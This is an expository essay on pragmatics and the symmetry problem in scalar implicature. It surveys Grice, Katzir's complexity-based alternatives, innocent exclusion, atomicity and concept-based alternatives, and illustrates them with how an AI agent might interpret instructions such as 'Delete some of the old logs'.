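# Which unstated alternatives an AI system should consider when it infers what an instruction means

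## Why unsaid options carry meaning, and why they cannot all count equally

Suppose a folder holds ten old log files, and a user tells a software agent, "Delete some of the old logs." Most people would understand that some of the logs should stay, although the user never mentioned keeping any. Literally, "some" means only "at least one", so an agent that deleted all ten would have complied, but few users would accept that defence.

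Pragmatics, a field shared by linguists and philosophers, studies how listeners get from what words mean to what a speaker means by them. Its usual explanation of the log case depends on the fact that the user could have typed "all" just as easily but didn't.

An AI system that follows instructions in ordinary language has to draw inferences of this sort, so it needs some view of which unsaid options count. Such an option is called an *alternative*, meaning something the speaker could have said, meant or done instead. An agent that ignores alternatives altogether may empty the folder. Counting every possible sentence as an alternative is no better, because the reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all" then leads equally well to "all".

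### How "some" comes to convey "not all"

The explanation starts from the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of conversation as joint work in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in a conversation usually share some purpose, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

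Speakers often seem to fall short of these maxims, and listeners then look for an explanation that lets them still assume the speaker is cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice coined the word *implicature* for what a listener infers beyond the literal meaning by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

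Applied to the log request, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The user typed "Delete some of the old logs", which fits any number of deletions from one to ten.
2. "Delete all of the old logs" was just as easy to type, and it is the stronger instruction. Whoever carries it out has carried out the "some" version too, while the reverse does not hold.
3. It matters to the job whether all of the logs should go, so a cooperative user who wanted them all gone would have typed "all".
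4. The user didn't type "all". So it is not the case that the user has settled on deleting every log.
5. The user presumably has a view, one way or the other, on whether every log should go. Given step 4, that view must be that some should stay.

Getting from step 3 to the conclusion requires a further premise, that the speaker knows whether the stronger sentence is true. The survey chapter *Approaches to scalar inferences* (2025) calls this the "competence assumption". Fox (2010), in *What is Pragmatics?*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses an imagined listener to show why it is needed. The listener can infer from the missing word only that the speaker was not in a position to make the stronger claim, because a speaker who didn't know whether it was true would also have left the word out. For an instruction, the nearest equivalent is that the user has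 made up their mind. A user who hasn't looked in the folder and only wants some disk space back may not have done so.

Still, "not all" is not part of what the word "some" means. Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature, and the user can cancel this one by adding "or all of them, if you like" without contradiction. Fox's notes apply the same test to a statement. A speaker can say that John did some of the homework and then add that, for all the speaker knows, he did all of it. If "some" meant "some but not all", the second remark would clash with the first.

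Linguists disagree about where the extra meaning comes from. On Grice's account, listeners infer it by reasoning about the speaker. On a rival account, which *Approaches to scalar inferences* compares with Grice's, the grammar contains a silent counterpart of "only", so "It is likely to rain" can mean "It is only likely to rain". Either way, the result is the literal meaning plus the denial of one or more alternatives. Schwarz and Wagner (2024), in *Symmetry resolution and blocking*, use the neutral word *strengthening* for this and leave the dispute aside. That seems right here too, since both accounts need a set of alternatives to deny.

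The unsaid option can be as small as a word ending. German *Löwe* covers lions of both sexes but in some contexts conveys "male lion". Bobaljik and Schmitt (2026), in *Strengthening lions*, pursue the hypothesis that this happens because the speaker could have added the feminine ending to make *Löwin*, "lioness", and did not.

### The same reasoning in reverse

Step 2 could instead use the unsaid instruction "Delete some but not all of the old logs." It too is stronger than what the user typed, and it is just as relevant to the job. A cooperative user who wanted some logs deleted and the rest kept would have said so. This user didn't, and presumably has a view on the matter, so the user wants all of them deleted.

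Each step is as good as the matching step in the original argument, but the conclusion is the opposite. Linguists call "all" and "some but not all" *symmetric alternatives* because they divide the literal meaning of "some" between them, so when "some" is true, denying either one asserts the other. The *symmetry problem* is to explain why listeners who hear "some" deny "all" rather than "some but not all". Buccola, Križ and Chemla (2021), in *Conceptual alternatives*, set out what follows from each choice of alternatives, and their result also applies to the log request.

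| Unsaid instructions that count | What the agent concludes |
| --- | --- |
| Only "Delete all of the old logs" | Some should go and some should stay |
| Only "Delete some but not all of the old logs" | All should go |
| Both | Neither; the user seems not to have settled the matter |

The bookkeeping is simple enough to write down. Schwarz and Wagner give strengthening the general form

strengthened meaning = literal meaning ∧ ¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ …

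where ∧ stands for "and", ¬ for "not", and each p is an alternative that the listener denies. Let S be "at least one log goes" and A be "all ten go". Denying A gives S ∧ ¬A, so between one and nine logs go. Denying "some but not all" gives S ∧ ¬(S ∧ ¬A), which reduces to A, so all ten go. Denying both gives a contradiction, and a sensible listener who meets it will give up the assumption in step 5 that the user had a settled view.

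Von Fintel and Heim (2002), in *Pragmatics in Linguistic Theory*, another set of MIT lecture notes, argue that relevance can't separate the pair. They suggest two laws that any notion of relevance ought to obey. If a claim is relevant, so is its negation, since settling one settles the other. And if two claims are relevant, so is the claim that both hold. Now suppose it matters whether any logs should go and whether all of them should. By the first law it also matters whether not all should go, and by the second it matters whether some but not all should, so both alternatives are relevant or neither is.

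In their example, only John and Mary are under discussion, somebody asks who called, and the answer is "John called." The listener wants complete information and assumes the speaker has it. If both had called, the speaker would have said "John and Mary called", so only John did. But if only John had called, the speaker would have said "John called and Mary didn't", so both did. The only conclusion left is that the speaker doesn't know whether Mary called. This is absurd, because it implies that a cooperative, fully informed speaker could never answer "John called". Likewise, a user who had decided whether to delete all the logs or only some could never properly ask for "some" to be deleted.

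People sometimes say "some" when they know whether "all" is true, and listeners then nearly always infer "not all" rather than "all". Schwarz and Wagner illustrate this with the sentence "Some players responded." A second speaker can object, "No, all of them did!", which makes sense only if the first speaker conveyed "not all". The objection "No, not all of them did!" sounds plainly wrong, so the first speaker can't have conveyed "all". This evidence rests on a judgement about which replies sound acceptable, with no count of how many people share it, but it is hard to imagine anyone hearing this sentence differently.

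Sometimes an outside fact determines which of two opposite unsaid remarks matters. Fox points out that the reasoning about the reference letter also works in reverse. If the teacher had thought the pupil a bad philosopher, the teacher would have said so, and the letter doesn't say so, so the pupil must be a good one. Nobody reads references like that, and Fox tentatively explains this by a known convention that references include only good things. The convention gives the teacher a reason to leave out a criticism even when it is true. Von Fintel and Heim describe the ideal solution to the symmetry problem in much the same terms. Speakers would routinely have a good reason not to say each troublesome alternative, even if they believed it. Von Fintel and Heim then search Grice's remaining maxims for a reason not to say "some but not all", and find that only brevity is any help.

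Another reply is that context determines which alternative counts, by making "all" more salient than "some but not all". This is disputed. Fox and Katzir (2011), in *On the characterization of alternatives*, argue that context can narrow the set of alternatives in many ways but can't keep one member of a symmetric pair while dropping the other, so a restriction on the form of the alternatives has to do that. *Symmetric and Interacting Alternatives for Implicature and Accommodation* tentatively allows that context does sometimes break the symmetry, and Schwarz and Wagner reject Fox and Katzir's assumption outright. The dispute matters a great deal for an AI system because, if context could always decide, a system that knew enough about the situation would need no general limit on alternatives.

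### Kroch's objection

The objection was raised before it had a name and before Grice's lecture was published. Kroch (1972), in *Lexical and Inferred Meanings for Some Time Adverbs*, a short report by a graduate student at MIT, cites Grice's lectures as unpublished. Kroch asks why a sentence such as "Before the arrival of the rebel army, the government forces controlled the town" suggests that they controlled it right up until the army arrived, when "before" strictly requires only that they controlled it at some earlier time. Kroch considers whether Grice's maxims could explain this, finds that they fit some examples badly, and then raises a more general complaint.

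Kroch's complaint uses the sentence "John ate the apple." A listener can reason that a speaker who meant the whole apple would have said "all of the apple", to avoid giving too little information. Since the speaker left out "all", they must have lacked the evidence to say it, and the sentence conveys only that John ate at least part of the apple. But the listener can equally reason that a speaker who knew only that much would have said "at least some of the apple". Since the speaker left that out, John ate the whole thing. People in fact draw the second conclusion, but the maxims support the first just as well, so Kroch denied that the maxims explain anything.

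Kroch's example differs a little from the modern one. Its two unsaid sentences, with "all of the apple" and "at least some of the apple", overlap, so they don't divide a meaning between them as "all" and "some but not all" do. Kroch also never mentions symmetry in the report. Schwarz and Wagner still credit Kroch with first observing the problem, which seems fair, because the example shows the same maxims giving opposite results for two omissions.

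Kroch looked for an explanation outside the maxims, drawing on what the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky called invited inference, the habit of hearing "If John comes, I will cheer" as a promise not to cheer if he stays away. Most later work instead kept reasoning of Grice's kind, or the silent "only", and restricted the alternatives that go into it. In 1972 Laurence Horn proposed fixed scales of words that compete with one another, and other linguists tried conditions of economy or brevity. By 2002 von Fintel and Heim's notes had a section headed "The Symmetry Problem". The debate continues in *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, an early-access article in the journal *Semantics and Pragmatics*, which disputes both the best-known restriction on alternatives and the claim that context can't break ties.

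Nearly all the examples in this literature are statements, about apples, callers and players. Grice worded his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he called that too narrow and said that the scheme needed extending to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others". He did not carry out the extension, and when one of his examples, a line of Blake's, turned out to be in the imperative, he replaced it with a statement to avoid complications. The conclusion of the standard argument is that the speaker *believes* the stronger sentence to be false, but steps 4 and 5 of the derivation for the log request replace this with a conclusion about what the user *wants*. The symmetry problem remains after that change, since it depends only on how the alternatives divide up the literal meaning, but it is less clear whether everything else carries over.

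### Sentences, meanings and actions

The word "alternative" covers three different things, and it is easy to slide between them.

An alternative can be an expression the speaker could have used, such as "Delete all of the old logs". Linguists usually state the symmetry problem in terms of such expressions.

An unstated alternative can also be a meaning the speaker could have had in mind, whether or not a short phrase exists for it. A user who asks to delete "some of the old logs" might mean all of them except those someone will want when last month's outage is reviewed. That meaning is definite, and those words are a lazy but natural way to type it.

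An alternative can also be an action that would comply with the request, such as deleting the four oldest files and leaving the other six. Grice gives a similar example, meant to show that his maxims also apply outside conversation. If two people are mending a car and one of them needs four screws, that person expects the other to hand over four, "rather than two or six". The alternatives here are handing over two screws or six, which are actions rather than sentences.

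"All" and "some but not all" are just two expressions, but they cover very different numbers of actions. With ten files, there are 1,023 different ways to delete at least one. One of these deletes every file, and the other 1,022 delete some and leave some. So when the agent correctly infers that the user meant "not all", it rules out only one action, though the most destructive one, and still has 1,022 to choose from. Even with a theory that identifies the right alternative sentence, an agent may lack most of what it needs to know before it acts.

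### A rule or a list

The quickest way to deal with the symmetry problem is to stipulate which alternatives count, for example that "all" competes with "some" but "some but not all" does not. Horn's scales do this for many sets of words, such as "and" with "or", "hot" with "warm", and "must" with "should" and "may". Von Fintel and Heim quote the linguist Gerald Gazdar's remark that such scales are, in some sense, "given to us".

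Once "some" and "all" are on the list of alternatives, ordinary logic predicts not only that "some" suggests "not all" but also that "not all" suggests "some", without a separate entry for negation. Fox notes that "John didn't do all of the homework" suggests that he did some of it. In the same way, "Don't delete all of the old logs" suggests that the user wants some of them deleted.

Buccola and colleagues object that once scales are used to explain inferences, they become a core part of the theory, which then needs an account of what counts as a scale. If a linguist puts "all" on the list of alternatives to "some", and leaves "some but not all" off it, because listeners infer "not all", then the list records the inference and can't also explain it. Someone building an agent faces the same problem. Suppose a user says "Compress the March logs." The agent must decide whether "Compress the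 March and April logs" counts as something the user could have said, which would imply that the April logs should stay as they are. It must decide the same about "Compress and encrypt the March logs." A list that covers only "some" and "all" has no entry for either, and whoever adds one must first decide what users mean by such instructions, which the list was supposed to help determine.

A principled limit is a rule fixed before anyone looks at the case. It determines which alternatives count for a new sentence, or how much each one counts, without relying on what people take that sentence to mean. The rule can therefore be shown to be wrong, which is hardly possible for a list that is extended after every surprise. It can still depend on context, such as what the two parties have just been discussing or the options open to this particular user, as long as it specifies in advance how these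 matter.

The rule does not have to rest on a single factor either. In *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, Swanson (2010) doubts that linguists should assume exactly one factor is relevant to every implicature of this kind, and says that finding one would be a major advance. A rule that combined several factors would still be principled if it specified in advance how they combine, but it would be harder to test because any of them could be responsible for a failed prediction.

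Five views on how to choose or weigh the alternatives are worth comparing. Four come from linguistics and one from research on how machines can infer human goals.

1. Roni Katzir's complexity limit counts only sentences that are no more complex than the one the speaker used.
2. Buccola and colleagues draw the alternatives from people's concepts as well as from the words of their language.
3. Probabilistic models of conversation can admit every alternative sentence and weigh each by what it costs to say.
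4. Schwarz and Wagner limit the conclusions instead of the alternatives, and block any strengthened meaning that a sentence no more complex would express literally.
5. Researchers who study how machines infer goals begin with the choice set, meaning the options from which they assume this person chose.

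## First view: count only sentences no more complex than the one used

The complexity limit began as a replacement for Horn's scales. A scale such as ⟨some, all⟩ orders words by strength, so in many sentences replacing a word with the next one on the scale makes the sentence more informative (Chemla and Singh 2014, *Remarks on the experimental turn in the study of scalar implicature*).

Strength alone can't determine which expressions form a scale. "Some but not all" is stronger than "some", just as "all" is, so if strength were the only requirement, ⟨some, some but not all⟩ would be a scale. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* illustrates a familiar test with apples. "Some, if not all, of the apples are red" sounds fine, while "All, if not some, of the apples are red" sounds odd. But a speaker adds "if not all" to take back the suggestion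 of "not all". ⟨some, all⟩ passes the test because listeners already infer "not all" from "some", so the test can't explain why they do.

### Measuring complexity

In *Structurally-defined alternatives*, Katzir (2007) proposed generating the alternatives from the speaker's own sentence instead of looking them up. The proposal was unusual. In a 2008 doctoral thesis, *Structural competition in grammar*, Katzir noted that most work on implicature had treated structural complexity as unimportant or as irrelevant to conversational reasoning.

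The proposal depends on the way linguists draw sentences as trees. Words join into phrases, phrases join into larger phrases, and each such unit is a constituent. In "Delete some of the old logs", "the old logs" is a constituent and "some of the" is not. Swanson quotes Katzir's definition, on which sentence ψ is no more complex than sentence φ (written ψ ≲ φ) if a finite series of steps turns φ into ψ. There are three kinds of step:

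- deletion, which removes a constituent;
- contraction, which merges neighbouring points in the tree;
- substitution, which replaces a constituent with another of the same grammatical category.

Replacements must come from a restricted set, because otherwise "some but not all" could replace "some" and the limit on complexity would exclude nothing. The set contains the words of the language, the constituents of the sentence itself, and constituents that are salient in the conversation. *From state to change of state by type-shift*, a later article that adopts this definition, points out that if constituents from the conversation are set aside, no alternative can have more nodes in its tree than the original sentence.

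Katzir then restated Grice's demand for information with this limit built in. A speaker should not use φ if there is another sentence ψ such that

ψ ≲ φ, and ⟦ψ⟧ ⊂ ⟦φ⟧, and ψ is weakly assertible.

The middle condition means that ψ is stronger than φ, because ψ is true in only some of the situations where φ is true. A sentence is weakly assertible if the speaker believes it is true, relevant and supported by the evidence. A listener who hears φ can therefore conclude that no stronger sentence of equal or lower complexity was weakly assertible.

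For the log request, this view counts "all" as an alternative to "some" but excludes its symmetric partner, "some but not all". "All" is a single word of the same category as "some", so one substitution yields "Delete all of the old logs". "Some but not all" needs extra words and therefore extra branches in the tree. None of the three steps adds branches unless the longer phrase is already in the conversation, and English has no single word with that meaning to substitute for "some".

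The other operations yield inferences that nobody would have thought to write a scale for. Suppose the user says "Delete all of the old logs." Removing "old" gives "Delete all of the logs", which is stronger because it covers the new ones too. The user didn't say that, so presumably some of the new logs should stay.

Replacing a phrase with one of its parts helps explain how listeners interpret "or". Bar-Lev and Fox (2020), in *Free choice, simplification, and Innocent Inclusion*, give the example "You are required to solve problem A or problem B", which suggests that neither problem in particular is compulsory. To infer this, a listener has to deny both "You are required to solve problem A" and "You are required to solve problem B". Each of these sentences comes from replacing "problem A or problem B" with one of its halves.

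The list includes the conversation because of an example from the linguist Yo Matsumoto. "It was warm yesterday, and it is a little bit more than warm today" conveys that yesterday was not a little bit more than warm. To infer this, a listener has to deny "It was a little bit more than warm yesterday". That sentence has more words than the speaker's own remark about yesterday, so Matsumoto concluded that brevity couldn't be what limits the alternatives. According to Schwarz and Wagner, Katzir answered that a phrase already present in the conversation counts as a single word.

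This also settles one of the questions about the March logs without anyone adding an entry to a list. If the user has already said "Compress and encrypt the February logs", then "Compress and encrypt the March logs" counts as an alternative to "Compress the March logs", and the agent can infer that the user doesn't want the March logs encrypted. Without the earlier instruction, the longer version doesn't count.

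This view has more trouble explaining why "Compress the March logs" implies leaving the April logs alone. "Compress the March and April logs" is too complex to count on its own, which leaves "Compress the April logs", one substitution away. But neither instruction implies the other, so the April one isn't stronger, and Katzir's principle covers only stronger sentences. Von Fintel and Heim's example raises the same problem. When "John called" answers the question of who called, it conveys that Mary didn't. "John and Mary called" is too complex to count, so the listener must reach that conclusion by denying "Mary called", which is not stronger than "John called".

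Anyone who accepts the complexity limit, it seems, must also let listeners rule out sentences that are logically independent of what the speaker said. Chemla and Singh report that many linguists accept this on other grounds. It is especially natural for those who believe in a silent "only", because the ordinary word "only" is commonly thought to rule out independent sentences too. The extension will cause problems when negation is involved, although it looks harmless so far.

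### Innocent exclusion

When several alternatives count, a listener can't always deny all of them. Bar-Lev and Fox give the example "Mary ate ice cream or cake", whose alternatives are that she ate ice cream, that she ate cake, and that she ate both. Each of these could be false while the sentence is true, but the listener can't deny both "ice cream" and "cake" without contradicting the sentence.

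In 2007 Danny Fox proposed a procedure for choosing the denials, called innocent exclusion. It has two steps.

1. Find every maximal set of alternatives that could all be false while the sentence is true. A set is maximal if adding any further alternative would produce a contradiction.
2. Deny only the alternatives that belong to all of these sets.

In symbols, for a sentence p with alternatives C,

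IE(p, C) = ⋂ {C′ ⊆ C : C′ is a maximal subset such that {¬q : q ∈ C′} ∪ {p} is consistent}

and the strengthened meaning is p together with the denial of everything in IE(p, C). For Mary's dessert there are two maximal sets, {ice cream, both} and {cake, both}. Only "both" belongs to each, so the listener concludes that she ate one or the other but not both. The exclusion is innocent in the sense that it doesn't commit the listener to one of the remaining alternatives over another.

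Applied to "Delete some of the old logs", the procedure gives these results.

| Alternatives that count | Maximal sets that could be false | In every set | Strengthened meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | {all} | "all" | Some should go and some should stay |
| "all" and "some but not all" | {all}; {some but not all} | Nothing | Some should go, perhaps all |

When the symmetric partner is present, the procedure returns the literal meaning unchanged. This is better than a contradiction, but it still leaves the agent free to empty the folder. Innocent exclusion doesn't solve the symmetry problem by itself, so the complexity limit has to remove the partner beforehand. Combining the two methods predicts that the inference should disappear wherever the permitted operations produce both members of a symmetric pair. This prediction is fairly vulnerable to counterexamples.

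### Why context may not choose between the two

Fox and Katzir argue that context cannot restore the inference by making one of the two alternatives irrelevant. Their argument builds on the two laws of relevance that von Fintel and Heim suggested.

On their account, grammar supplies a set of formal alternatives, and context selects from it. *Building Alternatives*, a conference abstract by Trinh and Haida, states the limit on that selection in a form that is easy to check. The selected set must include the sentence itself and every formal alternative that someone could construct from the set's members using "and", "or" and "not".

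Context can therefore drop "most" while keeping "some" and "all", because no combination of "some" and "all" means "most". But if "some but not all" is a formal alternative, context can't drop it while keeping "some" and "all", because it means exactly what "some" and "not all" mean together.

Some evidence supports the limit. Trinh and Haida consider the sequence "Bill passed some of the tests and failed some. John passed some of the tests." Because the first sentence uses the longer phrase, "John passed some of the tests and failed some" counts as an alternative alongside "John passed all of the tests". If context could favour the longer sentence, listeners should sometimes infer that it is false and conclude that John passed everything, but they don't.

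Trinh and Haida then tried an example that gives the listener every reason to care about failed tests. A speaker is talking about men who hope to avoid the Korean War draft, for whom failing a fitness test is good luck. The speaker says that Bill has been dealt a better hand than John, then that Bill passed some of the tests and failed some, while John passed some. Trinh and Haida judge that the sentence still can't mean that John passed them all. Their judgement seems right, but one example can't show that no context would allow that reading.

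### When the rival sentence is the simpler one

Breheny, Klinedinst and colleagues (2018), in *The Symmetry Problem*, tested the view on cases where the operations produce the wrong set of alternatives. One case, which Jacopo Romoli had raised earlier, requires only a negation. "John didn't do all of the homework" conveys that he did some of it. A listener can infer this by denying "John didn't do any of the homework", which differs from the original sentence by a single substitution.

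The operations also produce "John did some of the homework". Replacing "didn't do all of the homework" with its part "do all of the homework" removes the negation, and replacing "all" with "some" then gives the sentence. If John didn't do all of the homework, "he didn't do any" and "he did some" can't both be false, so innocent exclusion denies neither, and the inference that he did some is lost.

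The complexity limit excluded the unwanted alternative in the original case because that alternative was too long, but the limit doesn't exclude the one here, which is simpler than the sentence John's critic used. An agent that followed the rule would draw no conclusion from "Don't delete all of the old logs" about whether it should delete any of them.

One possible solution is to return to Katzir's original principle and deny only stronger sentences. "John did some of the homework" is not stronger than "John didn't do all of the homework", so it would not be denied, and the inference would return. But then "John called" would no longer convey that Mary didn't call, unless "John and Mary" had already come up.

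### Atomicity

Another case comes from Trinh and Haida. Somebody says "Bill went for a run and didn't smoke. John went for a run." This can convey that John smoked. The inference needs the alternative "John went for a run and didn't smoke", which the rule allows because the sentence about Bill contains the phrase "went for a run and didn't smoke".

But the listener can then replace "didn't smoke" with "smoked" inside the borrowed phrase, which gives "John went for a run and smoked". If John went for a run, exactly one of this and "John went for a run and didn't smoke" is true, so the two alternatives are symmetric. Fox and Katzir's limit on context prevents the listener from dropping either, so again there should be no inference.

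Trinh and Haida's remedy is the atomicity constraint, which treats any phrase taken from the stock of replacements as a sealed unit. A speaker or listener may insert the phrase but may not alter anything inside it. The derivation then stops after one step:

John went for a run → John [went for a run and didn't smoke] → ~~John [went for a run and smoked]~~

"John smoked" is still available, since "smoke" is a constituent in the conversation, and it would also block the inference. But this time context can exclude it. One can construct "John went for a run and smoked" from "John went for a run" and "John went for a run and didn't smoke", but one can't construct "John smoked" from them, because it would also be true if he had smoked without running.

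The constraint also fixes the homework case. When "do all of the homework" replaces the negated phrase, the "all" inside it can't then be changed to "some", so the only alternative left to deny is "John didn't do any of the homework". The exam example stays symmetric, as it should, because "John passed all of the tests" comes from changing a word in the speaker's own sentence, not a word inside a substituted phrase.

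This small change accounts for two inferences that people draw without predicting one that they don't. Trinh and Haida also give a separate reason to find it appealing. If alternatives must also be built from the bottom up, the process closely resembles the way grammar builds sentences, and they suggest that it may have been adapted from grammar.

Breheny and colleagues undercut part of this success by splitting the speaker's first sentence in two. The speaker says that Bill went for a run, adds in a separate sentence that he didn't smoke, and then answers a question about what John did with "John went for a run." This still suggests that John smoked, but "went for a run and didn't smoke" is no longer a constituent of any sentence, so the listener can't use it to build an alternative. The conversation does supply "John didn't smoke" and "John smoked", but each is the negation of the other.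 Context can't keep one as an alternative without the other, and the listener can't deny both, so the view doesn't explain the inference. It is hard to believe that the inference depends on whether the speaker joined two remarks with "and".

### A glass that is not full

Atomicity causes a bigger problem in another of their cases. "It's not the case that the glass is full" suggests that the glass is not empty either, and certainly doesn't suggest that it is empty.

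Replacing "full" with "empty" in "It's not the case that the glass is full" gives "It's not the case that the glass is empty". Removing the negation instead gives "The glass is full", and denying that only repeats the original sentence. Making both changes gives "The glass is empty". The conclusion the listener should draw depends on which of the two sentences about emptiness counts as an alternative.

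| Sentences about emptiness that count | Conclusion from "not full" |
|---|---|
| "Not empty" and "empty", as under the plain rule | Nothing further |
| "Not empty" alone, as under atomicity | The glass is empty |
| "Empty" alone | The glass is neither full nor empty |

Under the plain rule, "The glass is empty" and "The glass is not empty" cancel out, so the rule doesn't predict the inference. Atomicity removes "The glass is empty", because deriving it requires changing a phrase taken from inside the negation. The listener then denies the remaining alternative, "The glass is not empty", and concludes that the glass is empty, which is the opposite of what people understand. An agent that reasoned this way could take "The backup disk isn't full" to mean that the disk is empty.

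Only the last row of the table is right, and no version of the rule produces it. Swapping one word turns "not full" into "not empty", so any rule based on these operations has to count "not empty" as an alternative. A computer-checked reconstruction of the paper in Linglib, a code library of linguistic theories, reaches the same result in each row.

Denying only stronger sentences would also help here if atomicity were dropped. "Empty" is stronger than "not full", but "not empty" isn't, so the listener would deny only "empty". But by the same reasoning, a listener would infer "not short" from "not tall", and Breheny and colleagues observe that people don't. Nor do people infer "not dangerous" from "not safe", or "not opaque" from "not transparent". The plain rule correctly predicts no inference for these pairs, but only because it predicts none for any pair.

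Whether an adjective's scale has end points doesn't explain the difference. The scale for "transparent" is closed at both ends, the one for "safe" is closed at the top, and the one for "tall" is open at both ends, yet none of these adjectives behaves like "full". Breheny and colleagues leave the explanation open.

Atomicity still has supporters. *Keeping Disimplicature Simple*, a blog post by Speranza (2018), includes the summary of a reply to Breheny and colleagues. According to that summary, a natural refinement of Trinh and Haida's proposal meets Breheny and colleagues' challenges and accounts for further facts. But even a refined constraint on borrowed phrases cannot deal with symmetric alternatives that are single words.

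### Permitted, required and optional

The complexity limit works for "some" partly because English has no single word for "not all". Schwarz and Wagner point out that the limit would no longer help if such a word existed. Swanson had already found places where there is no such gap.

"Going to confession is permitted" conveys that going is optional, not that it is required. "Optional" and "required" are each a single word, so the rule counts both as alternatives. Because together they cover everything that is permitted, innocent exclusion rules out neither, and on this view the sentence would convey only its literal meaning. The same problem arises for "The heater sometimes squeaks", where the alternatives are "intermittently" and "constantly", and for the philosopher's remark that a statue is "possibly" identical to the clay it is made of, where they are "contingently" and "necessarily".

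Katzir's original principle does no better. Under it, a speaker who knows that confession is optional should say "optional", because it is stronger than "permitted" and no more complex. A speaker who knows that confession is required should say "required". An informed speaker could therefore never properly say "permitted", but Swanson notes that people use such sentences freely and without criticism.

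This case resembles ordinary instructions more than the glass and run examples do. A user who tells an agent "You're permitted to restart the server" has presumably left the choice to the agent. Under the complexity limit, the agent cannot infer this from the sentence.

A defender could reply that "optional" and "intermittently" are less common or less natural than their rivals. Swanson allows that something like this may be true, and mentions that Horn appealed to several such factors, including brevity and how well a word fits a stereotype. But a defender who says this gives up Katzir's claim that structure is the only relevant factor. Swanson concludes that the examples show complexity can't solve the symmetry problem in general, but don't show that it plays no part.

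### Simple sentences that nobody denies

All four cases so far involve a missing or mistaken inference from a pair of rivals. Feinmann (2025), in *On breaking symmetry by complexity*, raises a different problem, in which a single simple alternative leads the rule to predict an inference that nobody draws. "Julia bought a laptop" is stronger than "Julia bought a computer" and just as simple, so by the rule, saying that Julia bought a computer should convey that it wasn't a laptop. Likewise, "Julia killed Jane" should convey that she didn't murder her.

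A lack of relevance doesn't explain why these inferences are missing. If someone asks whether Julia has eaten all of the cookies, "No, she ate some" is a natural answer. But if someone asks whether she has bought a laptop, "No, she bought a computer" sounds wrong, even though the question makes laptops relevant.

One reply Feinmann considers is that "laptop" has a hidden symmetric partner meaning "desktop computer", so the two cancel out. Feinmann doubts that English has an equally simple expression for this, but that doubt is questionable, since "desktop" is an ordinary noun. The reply also wrongly predicts that "Julia bought a computer" should always suggest that the speaker doesn't know which kind she bought, since both alternatives would count. And English has no obvious word for shoes other than sneakers, yet "shoes" doesn't convey "not sneakers".

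Or perhaps "laptop" is underlyingly the longer phrase "laptop computer", and so too complex to be an alternative to "computer". That would remove the unwanted inference from "Julia bought a computer", but not the one from "Julia didn't buy a laptop". There the alternative is "Julia didn't buy a computer", which is stronger and no more complex. The view therefore wrongly predicts that people will infer that Julia bought some other computer, as they infer from "Julia didn't eat all of the cookies" that she ate some.

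Feinmann concludes that low complexity is not sufficient to make a sentence an alternative, and agrees with Matsumoto that it isn't necessary either. Katzir's treatment of borrowed phrases gives a reasonable answer on necessity, but the rule is harder to defend on sufficiency. An agent following the rule, if told to "order a computer for the new starter", would have to exclude laptops and, by the same reasoning, every other kind of computer that has a one-word name and no competing one-word term.

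## Second view: alternatives are drawn from concepts as well as words

The complexity limit treats "laptop" and "all" alike, because each is a single word that can replace another single word. Buccola and colleagues think the difference lies in the concepts behind the words. They propose that a listener compares the thought a speaker expressed with alternatives that are themselves thoughts the speaker could have expressed, and that thoughts built from more primitive concepts compete more strongly. A primitive concept is, roughly, one that people don't have to assemble from others. "All" would be primitive, whereas people would have to build "some but not all" out of "some", "and", "not" and "all".

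They illustrate primitiveness with birds. "Red birds" picks out a natural class. "Things that are red or are birds" is a strange class that includes strawberries and blue jays, and "red or a bird but not both" is stranger still, since it includes strawberries but not cardinals. This suggests that "and" is more primitive than "or", and that both are more primitive than "or but not both".

### Where swapping words goes wrong

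Their argument starts with the simplest way to generate alternatives, which is to replace one word with another. Katzir's operations go beyond replacing single words, but some of the same problems affect them too.

Suppose someone says "Some of Mary's cards are red" about ordinary playing cards, which are all either red or black. Replacing "some" with "all" gives "All of Mary's cards are red", and denying that gives the usual inference, that not all of her cards are red. Replacing "red" with "black" is just as simple and gives "Some of Mary's cards are black", but denying that would mean that all her cards are red. If both alternatives count, the speaker seems not to know whether Mary has any black cards. People sometimes understand the sentence that way and often infer "not all", but they never infer that all the cards are red. So only the "all" alternative can count without the other, and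 the length of the two sentences doesn't explain why.

The problem would not arise if listeners denied only stronger sentences, because "Some of Mary's cards are black" is not stronger than the original. But Buccola and colleagues doubt that listeners limit themselves in this way, since "I have red cards in my hand" may well suggest that the speaker has no black ones. They propose instead that "some" and "all" are more primitive than any colour, so listeners prefer to swap those. This might also explain why nobody takes "Julia bought a computer" to mean that she didn't buy a laptop. An AI system shouldn't apply this preference too strictly, though, because "Compress the March logs" does seem to exclude the April logs, even though "April" is no more primitive than "laptop".

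Their second example is "No one read all of the books", which suggests that somebody read at least some of them. The listener infers this by denying "No one read any of the books". Replacing "all" with "some" instead gives "No one read some of the books", which can only mean, if it means anything, that there are some books nobody read. Denying that would imply that every book had a reader, and people don't infer this. If "some" and "any" express one concept, replacing "all" with that concept gives the right alternative whichever word English requires. A rule about words could be changed to do the same, as the authors acknowledge.

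Some alternatives are not usable sentences. "Every dad called his daughter or her mother" suggests that not every dad called his daughter and that not every dad called his daughter's mother. To get the second inference by shortening the sentence, a listener would have to deny "Every dad called her mother", where "her" no longer has "his daughter" to refer back to. Linguists can repair this with a special interpretation of "her" or with hidden connectives, but the repaired alternative is then a logical structure rather than something a speaker would say.

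In other cases the language has no word for the alternative. "John broke all of his arms" is odd because it implies that he has more than two. The usual explanation is that an English speaker would have said "both" if he had two. French has no single word for "both", so the French sentence should sound fine, but *Jean s'est cassé tous les bras* is just as odd. French speakers seem to compare the sentence with a concept that French has no single word for. Similarly, when somebody asks who passed the exam, "Alice and Bill passed" conveys that nobody else did, even if the listener doesn't know the other students' names and has no good way to refer to them.

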